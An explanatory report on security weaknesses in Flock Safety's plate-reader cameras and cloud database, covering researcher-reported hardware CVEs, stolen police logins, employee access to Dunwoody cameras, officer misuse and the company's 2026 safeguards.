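# Security weaknesses in Flock Safety camera systems reported in 2026

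## How a Flock camera network works and where it can fail

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that makes roadside cameras and runs the online database police use to search what the cameras record. Its main product is the automated license plate reader (ALPR), a camera that photographs passing vehicles and turns each plate into a searchable record. In 2025 and 2026, independent researchers, journalists and one group of anonymous hackers reported weaknesses in the cameras, in how some of them connect to the internet, in Flock's web services and in police accounts. Engadget collected the early findings in June 2026 in *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, and more came out that September.

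In *Customers Own and Control Their Flock Data* (July 2026), Flock claimed to have more than 6,000 communities, 5,000 law enforcement agencies and 1,000 businesses as users. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to the company in August 2026 that it "boasts" more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and over 20 billion vehicle scans a month, according to his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*. But SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026) notes that Flock publishes no list that anyone could use to check the number of cameras. Volunteers at the mapping project DeFlock had plotted 133,607 plate readers of all makes by August 20, about 110,000 of them Flock's, and their map is probably incomplete. A later count of devices from Flock's own records is higher.

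### The devices and who owns them

A Flock camera is a small computer running a modified version of Android, the operating system found on most phones. A typical plate reader runs on solar power and sends its data over the cellular network, so a crew can install it quickly without laying cable. On the first-generation Falcon, one of Flock's plate readers, the firmware (the operating system and apps stored on the device) is based on Android 8.1. In *Flock Security Testing 2026*, Chris Castaldo, Flock's chief information security officer, concedes that this is an older system but says Flock's engineers write and install the security patches themselves (Castaldo, 2026).

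The company also sells the Condor, a video camera that pans, tilts and zooms and can follow people as well as vehicles. Its other products include gunshot detectors, drones, camera trailers, an on-site computer called the Compute Box, and software for searching and combining the data they collect. Plate readers now bring in less than half of Flock's new revenue, according to the company (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). This range matters for security because Flock's assurances often cover only one product. For example, the company's statement that its plate readers record vehicles and not people does not apply to the Condor.

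Flock owns the equipment, although customers own the data, so police departments do not patch their own cameras. Flock sends out fixes centrally, which Castaldo presents as an advantage because no town has to remember to install anything. However, a mistake in Flock's standard software can affect cameras in thousands of towns at once, and those towns depend on Flock to find and fix it.

### One car, one camera

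*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that a group of hackers pulled a camera down from above a road, copied nearly everything stored in it and gave the files to reporters. This helped outsiders learn what happens when a car passes. The camera took a burst of about 28 photographs of a typical vehicle, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Software on the device picked out the useful frames, cropped them and uploaded them over the cellular connection. Flock's servers apparently read the plate afterwards. Flock Safety likewise says in a sales brochure that the cameras send images to the cloud (computers that Flock rents from Amazon Web Services and reaches over the internet), where software identifies the characters on the plate.

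The resulting record contains the plate number and, where possible, the state, along with the pictures, the time and the camera's location. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026) also lists the vehicle's make, color, body type and distinguishing marks. Flock's software then compares the plate with "hot lists" of stolen cars, missing people and wanted vehicles. If it finds a match but has low confidence in the reading, it discards the reading. Otherwise it alerts officers, who are supposed to check the plate by eye before they stop anyone.

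The record doesn't include a name or address, but this offers limited protection because police can look up a plate's registered owner and records of the same car accumulate. According to SlashGear, a lawsuit by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, showed that Flock cameras had logged one Virginia resident 526 times and another 849 times in about four months. The second was logged around seven times a day, which is enough to work out where someone sleeps and works.

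How long Flock keeps data depends on the customer's contract, and that period determines how far back the records an intruder could steal would go. Flock's default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when the chief executive, Garrett Langley, cut it to seven. Langley (2026) wrote in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that existing customers would keep the periods they already had, and that detectives could keep particular records longer as evidence. City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* still gives 30 days. Gioino reported that the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found an agreement under which Flock keeps data for five years. Deletion is automatic. Colwell (2026), in *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?*, describes a rule in Amazon's storage service that erases each file when its retention period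 ends.

### The officer in another state

Officers can search for a car by full or partial plate, or by description alone. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, Providence police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but not its plate number. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras, Gioino writes, and found that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. The pictures showed the plate number, which led police to a rental company. Flock's FreeForm feature accepts plain-language descriptions, and 404 Media found that officers also use it to search for people by clothing and sometimes by race.

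By default, only the customer that paid for a camera can see its data. But Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon in August 2025 that 75% of its police customers had joined its National Lookup Tool, which opens a department's cameras to every other enrolled department, according to Wyden's letter to the company. One likely reason is that Flock lets a department search the whole country only if it shares its own cameras. On May 9, 2025, an officer of the Johnson County Sheriff's Office in Texas used National Lookup to search plate readers in several states for a woman who, according to the reason entered for the search, "had an abortion." Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two members of Congress, raised that search in a letter to Langley.

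Flock Safety tells the public that businesses and neighborhood associations can share their data with police but can never search police data. In its account of how it adapts to state laws, the company says it keeps federal agencies out of the statewide and national pools, and it wrote to California agencies that it had switched off National Lookup there. Since August 2026 it has promised cities a filter to limit which kinds of offense outside agencies may search for. These limits are all settings in software that Flock runs, and they protect a town only as long as they work as the town believes they do.

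### Four places where the system can fail

An attacker can start with the camera itself. Someone who steals one gets any pictures still on it and the firmware, which shows how the device works and may contain secrets. Root access, meaning full control of the operating system, is more valuable because an intruder could use it to install malicious software on a camera that stays in place and keeps working. Flock Safety says in an FAQ published by the city of Westfield, Indiana, that images don't stay on the device long after upload. The company also says that a camera gives no way into other cameras or the cloud. Anyone who has a camera can test both claims, and researchers and hackers have since tested the first.

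If a camera accepts internet connections from any address and requires no password, a stranger can watch from home without touching the camera. In December 2025, according to Engadget, the YouTuber Benn Jordan found at least 70 Flock cameras in roughly this condition, many of them Condors. An intruder gains live video, and perhaps recordings, from each exposed camera. This is less than a database of plates would provide, but the video shows people's faces and what they are doing, which plate records do not.

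The cloud holds the most data. It stores every customer's records, which are kept apart by software rather than physical distance. Programs that use cloud services identify themselves with keys, strings of characters that work much like passwords. A hard-coded key is written into the software itself, where anyone who obtains the software can read it. The harm from a leaked key depends on what it gives access to, which may be only a map-drawing service or may be the stored images. Flock encrypts its stored data, scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it, and Colwell relies heavily on this point. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the disks, but it does little against someone who uses valid credentials, because the system unscrambles the data for them as it would for any customer.

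An intruder can also get in through a user's account, which takes no technical skill beyond obtaining a password. A stolen police login lets the thief search whatever the officer could. Since most departments have joined National Lookup, that can include cameras across the country, and Wyden warned the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 that hackers or foreign spies could use a single customer account to track Americans nationwide. A login from a small-town department may therefore expose far more data than a camera stolen from the same town. The usual remedy is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, besides the password. Flock offered it for years but made it compulsory only at the beginning of August 2026. Police data is also subject to the security rules of the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services division (CJIS), which weak logins may also violate.

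### Vulnerability, exposure, breach, misuse

Much of the later argument between Flock and its critics is about whether to call an event a vulnerability, an exposure, a breach or misuse. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner did not intend to allow, whether or not anyone has used it. An exposure means that data or a device is open to people who should not reach it, even if nobody has noticed. In a breach, someone without permission has entered a system or taken data. Misuse, which requires no flaw in the system, means that someone with a valid account searches for a reason the rules forbid, as when an officer looks up a former partner.

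A vulnerability may cause an exposure, which becomes a breach once somebody takes advantage of it. A search made with a stolen password is harder to classify, because the software works as designed and the log shows an officer's name. It is a breach rather than misuse because the person searching is an outsider.

In *What Makes a Public Safety Platform Secure?* (2026), Flock says that its cloud platform has not been hacked, and distinguishes a broad breach of customer data from a problem in one camera that it had never deployed. That distinction is fair but limited. H.C. van Pelt writes for Have I Been Flocked, a site where people can check whether police have searched for their plate. In *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (2026), van Pelt objects that Flock's claim is true only because it leaves out hardware flaws, cameras open to the internet, access by contractors and abuse of accounts. A city needs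 to know which of these four routes exposed the data to decide whom to hold responsible, even if the difference matters little to a resident whose movements have reached a stranger.

In January 2026, police in Mountain View, California, found that a "statewide" search setting had let agencies they had never approved search 29 of the city's 30 plate readers. No one had broken in, and the outside officers had valid accounts. The city called it a system failure on Flock's part. "Exposure" is probably the right word, though in such cases it may be impossible to establish whether it was ever more than that. The city also reported that Flock had kept no records for a period in which federal offices had searched its data, so the city could not determine whether those offices had received any plate information. This is hard to reconcile with Flock's public statement that it keeps search records permanently.

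### How flaws are reported and scored

Researchers or a product's maker can have a vulnerability entered in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalog that gives each flaw its own number. The nonprofit MITRE runs the catalog. Flock registered flaws there after a researcher reported them in 2025, according to Flock Safety (2025). A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization allowed to issue entries itself, often for its own products. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy that sets out how outsiders can report a flaw and what they may do while looking for one. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its systems and report how they got in.

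A CVE entry usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10. On the common scale, 9 and above is critical, 7 to 8.9 is high, 4 to 6.9 is medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 is low. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm that would do to the affected system. Other things being equal, a flaw that requires physical access to the device scores lower than one that works over the internet. The basic score doesn't account for how many devices share the flaw or whether anyone has exploited it, so a flaw with a medium score could affect every camera in a city. The CVE catalog also doesn't cover misuse of a valid login, such as an officer using one to search for a former partner.

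## The hardware flaws researchers published in 2025

Jon Gaines, a professional security tester who publishes as GainSec, appears to have done the earliest public study of Flock's hardware. Gaines got into a Flock device late in 2024 and reported flaws in the plate reader and the gunshot detector in February 2025 by Gaines's account, or in March by Flock's. In a video that Benn Jordan released in November 2025, Gaines recalls that Flock replied within about a day and a half and talked about a joint public statement. On May 5, Flock published its own security alert, which didn't mention Gaines. Gaines's first detailed write-ups followed on June 19, with more in September.

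Gaines (2025) reported 45 vulnerabilities, 22 of them with CVE numbers, in *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, a white paper published on November 5. Six days later Gaines released a revised version with 51 findings, 22 CVE numbers and eight more pending, and later accounts repeat these figures. CVELogic's *flocksafety CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* and Radical Notion's *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities* both show only 15 entries for the company in the public catalog. The other seven may be numbers that MITRE had reserved but never published.

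Gaines bought the devices second-hand. According to Flock Safety, the research covered plate readers, gunshot detectors, the Compute Box, the Android apps on those devices, and Flock apps in public app stores. The Condor video camera isn't on that list. Jordan obtained several more devices and repeated Gaines's tests. He demonstrated six of the problems in the video, in which a Guardian reporter took control of a camera. Jordan acknowledged that these devices might differ from the ones in use, though he knew of no reason why they would.

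### What the flaws let an attacker do

The table groups the 15 catalog entries by kind. The security blog SimeonOnSecurity collected the scores in *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation's Largest Private Surveillance Network*, after checking each entry against the official catalog in September 2026.

| Flaw | Products | Entries | Score | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
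| Open debugging interface | Plate reader, gunshot detector | 2 | 6.4 | The device itself |
| Passwords written into the software | Plate reader, gunshot detector | 3 | 2.2 | The device itself |
| Unencrypted program code | Plate reader, gunshot detector | 2 | 2.0 | The device itself |
| Control functions without a login | Plate reader, Compute Box | 1 | 9.8 | A connection to the device's local network |
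| Private key stored with its password | Plate reader, Compute Box | 1 | 9.8 | A copy of the app |
| Other credentials in apps | Plate reader, Compute Box | 2 | 6.2 and 7.5 | A copy of the app |
| Wi-Fi credentials left over from development | Plate reader | 1 | 7.5 | A copy of the firmware |
| Missing startup checks and unsafe firmware loading | Compute Box | 3 | 5.4 to 7.5 | The device itself |

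None of these entries covers the age of the operating system, one of Gaines's main complaints. The white paper identified it as Android Things 8.1, a version of Android for connected devices that lost support in 2021, and Jordan counted more than 900 published flaws in it. Castaldo (2026), in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*, replies that Flock has never used Android Things and that it patches its own cut-down version of the Android supplied by the chipmaker Qualcomm. The figure of 900 probably overstates the danger, since removing a feature such as text messaging also removes its flaws. But van Pelt, in *Trust Me, Bro*, points out that Qualcomm issued its last security update for the Falcon's chip in late 2020, and that Flock can't patch the proprietary parts of Qualcomm's software. This objection applies whatever the system is called. An old operating system mainly helps an attacker who already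 has some access and wants full control. Outsiders could later check Castaldo's account of the patching against the firmware that hackers copied in 2026.

Jordan's video made the wireless flaws famous. Someone with physical access to a Falcon or a Sparrow, its wired-power counterpart, can make it open its own Wi-Fi network. The researchers said every camera they tried had the same password for that network. Once connected, a visitor could use functions meant for technicians without logging in, including to restart the camera, read its logs or take it over completely. Gaines also packaged the method in a tool simple enough for a beginner, and the Guardian's reporter spent most of the attack waiting for the network to start.

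Another wireless weakness can be exploited without touching the camera. Some of Jordan's plate readers automatically connected to a Wi-Fi network he controlled, because their firmware was still set to join networks with certain names. Some did so only without a cellular signal, while others used his network instead of cellular even when they had a SIM card. Jordan found readable login credentials in the traffic. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59409* (2025) confirms part of this, reporting that Flock shipped plate readers to customers with Wi-Fi credentials from its own development work still in the firmware. An attacker would have to be within radio range, but could be in a parked car.

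A debugging interface is a connection that engineers use to inspect and control a device during development. Manufacturers normally close it before sale, but Flock's plate readers and gunshot detectors shipped with insufficiently protected debugging interfaces. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47822* (2025) records the flaw in the plate reader. Jordan also found USB ports on the outside of the Compute Box's case, so someone next to the box could plug in a device to take control of it and then walk away. The risk depends on where the customer keeps the box.

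The credentials in the apps are a different problem, because an attacker needs only a copy of the software to get them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59406* (2025) describes a secret for the service that handles logins, and *CVE-2025-59405* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a key for a commercial monitoring service. According to both entries, anyone can recover such secrets by taking the app apart. Once someone has done so, mounting the cameras out of reach offers no protection, and Flock has to replace the secret and update the devices that rely on it. Neither entry shows what an outsider could do with the credential, which might be anything from sending false status reports to impersonating a camera.

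Gaines and Jordan also read the files on their cameras without breaking any encryption. This contradicts Flock Safety's claim in the Westfield FAQ that it encrypts footage "throughout its entire lifecycle." Jordan found images older than seven days and pictures of himself that contained no plate, and Gaines found images that a camera had taken in the factory. These images are weaker evidence about cameras in use, because Flock's cameras are supposed to delete an image after uploading it. A camera with no link to Flock's cloud can't upload, so it may keep images that a connected one would delete.

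Flock also shipped the Compute Box with its startup security checks switched off. Phones and computers usually run these checks to make sure nobody has tampered with the operating system. Without them, anyone who gets hold of a box can install an altered system that keeps running after a restart. The box had this flaw even though, according to SimeonOnSecurity, it runs the much newer Android 13.

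### The two scores of 9.8

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds ratings to many catalog entries, did assign both scores of 9.8, but they are less informative about Flock's cameras than the word "critical" suggests.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025) covers the control functions that require no login. CISA first rated the flaw 6.5 (medium), and Enginsight's *CVE-2025-59403* still lists that rating. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025) shows that CISA raised it to 9.8 on November 24, 2025, less than three weeks after the white paper. CISA had originally assumed limited damage but now assumed complete loss of control, which fits what Gaines and Jordan demonstrated.

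The new score is also calculated for an attacker who can strike from anywhere on a network. But MITRE describes an attacker on the same local network as the camera, and the score under the standard formula is then 8.8, which is high but not critical. If the attacker must first touch the camera to open its Wi-Fi network, the score is 6.8. Gaines, who called the wireless takeover "gated," seems to accept this limit. Even on assumptions favorable to Flock, the flaw is of medium rather than low severity.

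MITRE's *CVE-2025-59407* (2025) describes a private key that Flock stored in an app along with the password protecting it. This was plainly a mistake, since a password stored with the key doesn't protect it. CISA rated the possible impact as total and had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw. The entry doesn't identify what the key unlocks, which could be something important on every camera or something trivial, so an outsider can't tell whether the severity score of 9.8 is right.

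The seven entries published in June 2025, which cover the kinds of flaw Flock itself had submitted, score much lower. Five score between 2.0 and 2.2, and the two debugging flaws score 6.4. Scorers disagree about some of these. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-47823* (2025) shows that the National Vulnerability Database scores the plate reader's built-in password flaw at 4.6, more than twice the original 2.2. The average across all 15 entries is 5.6, according to Radical Notion.

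### How much protection a pole gives

Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), the notice of May 5, called the flaws "not material" and rated their severity and the likelihood of an attack as low. It said an attacker would need to understand debugging and reach the device, which usually sits on a pole "several feet above normal height." The company argued that even then the attacker would find little footage or audio, because a camera stores footage only briefly and a gunshot detector holds at most 50 seconds of audio. In its response to the white paper that November, Flock Safety added that an attack would require "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware" and that customers didn't need to do anything.

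Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Kapko (2026) in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* that "these cameras sit on poles on public streets." Needing physical access is less of an obstacle with a plate reader than with a computer in a locked room, because the reader stands unattended at the roadside day and night. Jordan describes cameras about seven feet up, held on with hose clamps. In *Federal Insecurity*, van Pelt writes that the attack takes only "YouTube and a ladder." Flock's argument that an attacker would need specialist knowledge was reasonable in May but hard to defend in November, after Gaines had built a tool that beginners could use.

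Flock is right that an attacker has to visit each camera and might be seen doing it. That requirement makes it impractical to take over thousands of cameras, and impossible to do so from abroad by this route. It offers much less protection against someone interested in one particular road, such as a stalker or a burglar.

Flock's argument about stored footage is also incomplete because it covers only the pictures already on the camera. An intruder with full control could install software that copies every new picture, or use the camera's internet connection for other attacks. Jordan also warns that someone could alter or replace images, which might lead a court to question plate-reader evidence. This risk is plausible but undemonstrated, since neither researcher showed a false image reaching Flock's cloud. If such tampering worked, police could stop the wrong driver or fail to find a car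 that had passed the camera.

The FBI's rules for police data don't treat a pole as a secure location. As van Pelt reads them, the rules require certified encryption for criminal justice information stored outside a secure location, and they give a contractor 15 days to fix the most serious flaws. In September 2025 Robert Otten, a senior security manager at Flock, signed a promise to follow those rules for Story County, Iowa. The state had investigated the county's contract after van Pelt complained. Van Pelt concludes that Flock was either breaking the rules or making a false certification. That conclusion depends on whether a photograph of a passing car counts as criminal justice information, and van Pelt expects Flock to argue that the rules don't cover its cameras.

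### From one camera to the rest

A way to get from one hacked camera into others would be far more serious than the hacking of any single camera, because the attacker would not need to physically reach each one. Researchers found similarities between cameras that could help an attacker do this. The cameras shared a Wi-Fi password, ran the same apps, and contained the same kinds of secrets, so an attacker who had studied one at home could hack others more quickly at the roadside.

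But neither Gaines nor Jordan showed how to get remotely from one camera into another, or from a camera into Flock's cloud. Jordan said he had never knowingly accessed a Flock server, which was prudent because doing so without permission could be a crime. Whether the flaws affect Flock's cloud is the most important question, and this work neither confirms nor refutes the company's claim that they don't.

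The published findings don't support Van Pelt's further claim that the cameras hold credentials for a database of everything Flock collects nationwide. A camera needs permission to upload its pictures, but a well-designed system would not also let it search pictures from other cameras. An authorized penetration test could establish whether Flock's system properly restricts this access.

There is also little sign of criminals using the flaws. Radical Notion finds none of Flock's flaws in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, although working attack code is public for two of the flaws. This is only mildly reassuring, because somebody would have to notice an attack on a roadside camera before CISA could list the flaw it used.

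### Where the test cameras came from

In March 2026 Castaldo objected for the first time that the person who contacted Flock had "illicitly acquired" the camera. He also said the device had never been set up for a customer or received the updates that cameras get when they register with Flock's cloud. He argued that most of the findings would have been "moot" if the researcher had let it connect. He conceded that the findings were legitimate but said Flock had already discovered all of them and had either fixed them or scheduled the fixes for 2025.

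According to Gaines's white paper, the devices came from "secondary marketplaces," and Jordan said that, to the best of his knowledge, he had acquired all of his legally. Van Pelt calls the accusation defamatory and notes that buying hardware isn't a crime. Castaldo offered no evidence of how the camera left Flock's possession. Still, Flock normally keeps ownership of its cameras, so it is fair to ask how any reached a resale site. A seller may have had no right to sell one even if the buyer acted honestly, but how the cameras were obtained doesn't affect whether the flaws were real.

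Castaldo's stronger argument is that the tested cameras were missing updates. If a routine update would have fixed the flaws, tests on a camera straight out of the box are weak evidence about cameras in use. However, Jordan reported the same problems on several devices from different sources. SimeonOnSecurity writes that researchers also reproduced the takeover on cameras connected to Flock's cloud, but gives no details of those tests. Castaldo did not name the updates or the flaws each one fixed, although doing so could have settled the matter.

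The two sides also disagree about how Flock treated the people who reported flaws. Castaldo says Flock offered to work with the researcher in good faith, even though the camera fell outside its reward program, and that the researcher declined. In Jordan's video, one of the researchers says Flock's reward offer was vague and came with a nondisclosure agreement. Accepting those terms could have prevented the public from learning about the flaws.

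### What Flock has fixed

The older catalog entries provide the clearest evidence of repairs. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025) lists plate-reader firmware up to version 2.2 as affected, and SimeonOnSecurity lists gunshot-detector versions before 1.3. Later versions are presumably free of those seven flaws. In its May alert, Flock promised remote updates and better factory settings for new devices, but said it saw no need to "remediate devices currently deployed."

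The eight entries from October 2025 are the more serious group, but there is less public information about whether they have been fixed. NVD's *CVE-2025-59403*, which covers the functions without a login, links to Gaines's write-ups and Flock's product pages, but not to a patch or notice from the company. The entry for the monitoring key is much the same, even though it was last changed in June 2026. Flock may well have fixed these flaws without announcing it, as Castaldo's account implies, but a police department cannot confirm this from the public record.

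According to van Pelt, Gaines wrote in November 2025 that Flock had not confirmed fixing, or planning to fix, any of the reported issues. Van Pelt also claims that Flock disclosed nothing until that month, which is wrong, because GCVE's entry was last updated on September 2 and cites Flock's alert. There is better evidence for van Pelt's claim that Flock did not warn customers directly. The Iowa Department of Public Safety, which uses Flock and oversees the FBI's data rules in the state, confirmed that it had received no direct warning. Since October 2026 Flock has been able to issue CVE entries for its own products, so it could now publish the version that fixes each flaw.

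## Stolen police logins and access by Flock staff

An intruder with a stolen police login can search the database from anywhere without exploiting a flaw in Flock's software, whereas the hardware attacks of 2025 each gave an intruder control of one camera.

### The letter to the Federal Trade Commission

On November 3, 2025, Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Flock for negligent security. Their main complaint was that Flock offered two-factor login but did not require it, as the company had confirmed to Congress that October.

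Congressional staff found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts using a public search tool run by the security company Hudson Rock. The company tracks infostealers, which are malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. 404 Media reporters had also found government users' Flock logins in the same kind of data, according to *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections*. Benn Jordan sent the lawmakers a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where someone appeared to be selling Flock accounts.

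This is good evidence that passwords were stolen but not that hackers used them, since neither the lawmakers nor 404 Media identified a search that a hacker made with one. The letter doesn't separate police accounts from those of Flock's other customers. Flock says those customers can't search police data. Some of the passwords may have been out of date. The count of 35 accounts is a minimum, though, and comes from a single tool.

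Wyden and Krishnamoorthi also criticized the two-factor login methods Flock offered. These included codes sent by text message, which a criminal can intercept or collect with a fake login page. Flock had no built-in support for phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key that works only with the real site. CISA calls these methods the "gold standard."

The lawmakers argued that leaving two-factor login optional is an unfair business practice under the FTC Act. They cited four cases in which the FTC had taken that position against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud. Smalley describes these as settlements in *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity practices*, so they show how the agency has read the law but not that a court would agree. The lawmakers also cited a California statute that requires operators of plate readers to maintain reasonable security.

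Flock's legal chief, Dan Haley, replied that two-factor login was on by default and that 97% of law enforcement users had adopted it, according to SC Media's *FTC sought to probe Flock Safety's cybersecurity protections*. The default dated from November 2024 and covered new customers, according to Apostol's *Stolen Police Logins Raise Flock Safety Surveillance Camera Security Concerns*, so a department that had joined earlier could still be without it. If the 97% also holds for agencies, about 150 of the 5,000 police customers that Flock claimed were still relying on passwords alone, and a thief could choose to target those departments.

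The FTC didn't respond when Smalley asked about the letter, and it doesn't appear to have announced any action on it since. Flock made two-factor login mandatory nine months later. Langley didn't say in the announcement whether Flock had dropped text-message codes or added phishing-resistant methods. Two-factor login also protects less against infostealers that copy the browser files that keep a user logged in, which may let a thief skip the login page.

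### A detective's password in Palos Heights

In the best-documented case of an outsider using a police login, a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) officer ran several searches through the account of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. The news site Unraveled Press revealed the searches in August 2025. The detective belonged to a DEA task force and confirmed that its members commonly used his login. The department turned on two-factor login only after a 404 Media reporter identified the sharing, according to a memo by the town's deputy police chief.

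In an October 2025 letter to Flock, Wyden described other cases, in several places, of local police giving their passwords to federal agents, who used them for immigration-related searches. Sharing passwords gives federal agencies access even when a town has decided to keep them out of its cameras, and the log attributes the search to the wrong person. Two-factor login makes sharing harder because the account's owner has to approve each login from a new computer, but an officer who wants to help a colleague can still approve it.

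Flock gave some federal agents their own logins. In 2025 the company ran a pilot program with four federal agencies, including Customs and Border Protection, which made about 200 searches, and Homeland Security Investigations, which made about 175. Flock meanwhile told police customers that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both, so customers were making decisions about sharing data based on false information. Flock later admitted to Wyden's office that the statement was wrong and blamed "internal miscommunication." The pilot had ended by September 2025.

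### Flock employees in Dunwoody

Flock staff can also access customers' cameras. Jason Hunyar, a resident of the Atlanta suburb of Dunwoody, used a public records request to obtain the city's Flock access log for January 2025 to March 2026. In *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*, he reported that company employees had viewed both public and private cameras. Some of the cameras were at the Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta, including in its pool area and children's gymnastics room, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. Flock confirmed that sales employees had used the city's cameras to demonstrate its products to police departments elsewhere.

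Flock answered that Dunwoody belonged to its "demo partner program" and had authorized selected employees to show new features on the city's cameras. Engineers may also enter accounts to fix faults, with the customer's permission. The company called the accusation of spying on children false and said strangers were now calling its employees predators. The log records which cameras employees opened, but not their motives or what was on the screen, so it can't confirm Engadget's description of employees watching children swim.

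One alarming entry shows that a Flock employee searched Dunwoody's cameras for "Star of David." According to Flock Safety's *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, the employee was demonstrating a filter meant to block offensive searches, and it blocked that phrase but allowed a harmless one, "cowboy hat."

The weak point in Flock's defense is that its answer to 404 Media cited the city's consent but not that of the community center, a private organization. Flock itself says police can view private cameras only if the owner allows it, "for crime-solving and security purposes." A sales demonstration serves neither purpose, as van Pelt also objects in *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense*. The center may have agreed to broader use, but Flock would need to show that it did.

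The demonstrations also contradict what Flock told the public. Flock promised in its FAQ that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage." In a January 2026 statement quoted by van Pelt, the company said employees opened customer data only in controlled circumstances "for support or maintenance." Van Pelt says Flock's standard contract lets the company look at data whenever it believes in good faith that it needs to. He also says that foreign freelancers have reviewed images and audio from Flock's devices, and that the company has not publicly explained how it vets them.

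Dunwoody renewed its contract anyway. Flock agreed to stop using the city for demonstrations and said it would train employees to choose less sensitive places, such as retail parking lots. It also argued that the episode reflected well on its transparency, because it keeps access logs that residents can obtain. This is a fair point, since Hunyar could not have discovered the viewing without such a log. But the discovery came only after the fact, and only because a resident requested the log.

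Flock also runs an account in the name of a police department that doesn't exist. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* found that "Flock City PD - Law Enforcement Demo" searched Dunwoody's real camera network about 294 times in 2025, with searches in every month. Three other accounts, with names indicating administrators, engineers and a "real-time crime center," made about 55 more searches in total. By the site's count, Flock-linked accounts searched Dunwoody more than 1,000 times that year, so most of the searches came from other accounts.

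Dunwoody's agreement with Flock may allow all of this. The count shows that Flock was using real drivers' movements where made-up data might have worked, but not that the test department searched cities outside the demo program. An officer from another city who sees "Flock City PD" in an audit could also easily mistake it for a real police force.

### Officers who search for partners and exes

Flock's software checks who an officer is and which cameras the officer's department may search, but it cannot verify that the officer has a proper reason to look for a particular car. A Florida officer allegedly looked up his estranged wife's vehicle more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, according to Gioino, who reported his arrest that August. Two-factor login does not prevent this kind of misuse, because the person logging in is the account's real owner. The *Washington Post*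 found nearly 50 officers whom prosecutors or others had accused of misusing the cameras, many of them to follow current or former partners. The Institute for Justice lists more than 150 cases, but these include camera misreadings as well as abuse.

In June 2026, Flock gave 404 Media a much lower figure, "15 incidents of abuse." According to Engadget, the company was referring to incidents that had surfaced because of its transparency and accountability features, so the figure is not an estimate of all abuse. Engadget adds that most victims of stalking learned of it by looking up their own plates on sites such as Have I Been Flocked, which use search logs that police release. Flock has made those logs less useful. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company removed officers' names, the plates they searched for and their typed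 reasons from the audits that departments receive of outside searches. Flock said it did this to protect investigations and officers' safety. As a result, a town can no longer tell from its own audit whether an outside officer is repeatedly searching for the same woman.

### What the new safeguards would stop

Wyden's October 2025 letter quotes a Flock spokesperson saying "it is not Flock's job to police the police." The company partly moved away from that position on August 13, 2026, when it announced controls on how officers search. Fortune (2026) reports that police customers have until January 1 to adopt the compulsory ones. The table also includes two-factor login.

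| Safeguard | When it applies | What it is best at stopping | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | Compulsory since early August 2026 | Outsiders with a stolen password | Officers who share access or misuse their own account |
| Audit Assistance | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026 | Repeated searches for one person | A single search |
| Automatic lockout | Announced August 2026 | Long-running abuse of any police account | Searches that look routine |
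| Case codes | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026 | Casual searches with no case behind them | A false or borrowed code |
| Offense filter | Announced August 2026 | Outside searches for purposes a city forbids | A false offense |
| Seven-day retention | Default for new police customers | Searches of a person's older movements | Searches of the past week |

Audit Assistance is the most promising of these against stalking. Before its launch in April 2026, checking searches was "manual, tedious, and reactive," according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology*. The tool flags odd patterns for a supervisor, such as an officer looking up the same plate day after day, as the Arizona Daily Star explains, or entering several case numbers for it. There is some evidence that it works. Techlicious (2026) reports that the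 sheriff of Bibb County, Georgia, credited it with exposing three former deputies, whom the office arrested on suspicion of tracking people they knew personally.

However, only about a third of Flock's police agencies had turned the tool on by August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Those that did may also be the most willing to act on a warning. Flock's lockout automatically suspends a suspicious account, but someone in the department then decides whether to restore it. That check is weak if the reviewer is the officer's friend, or if the suspected officer runs the department. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* also concludes that many of the changes depend on customers to enforce them.

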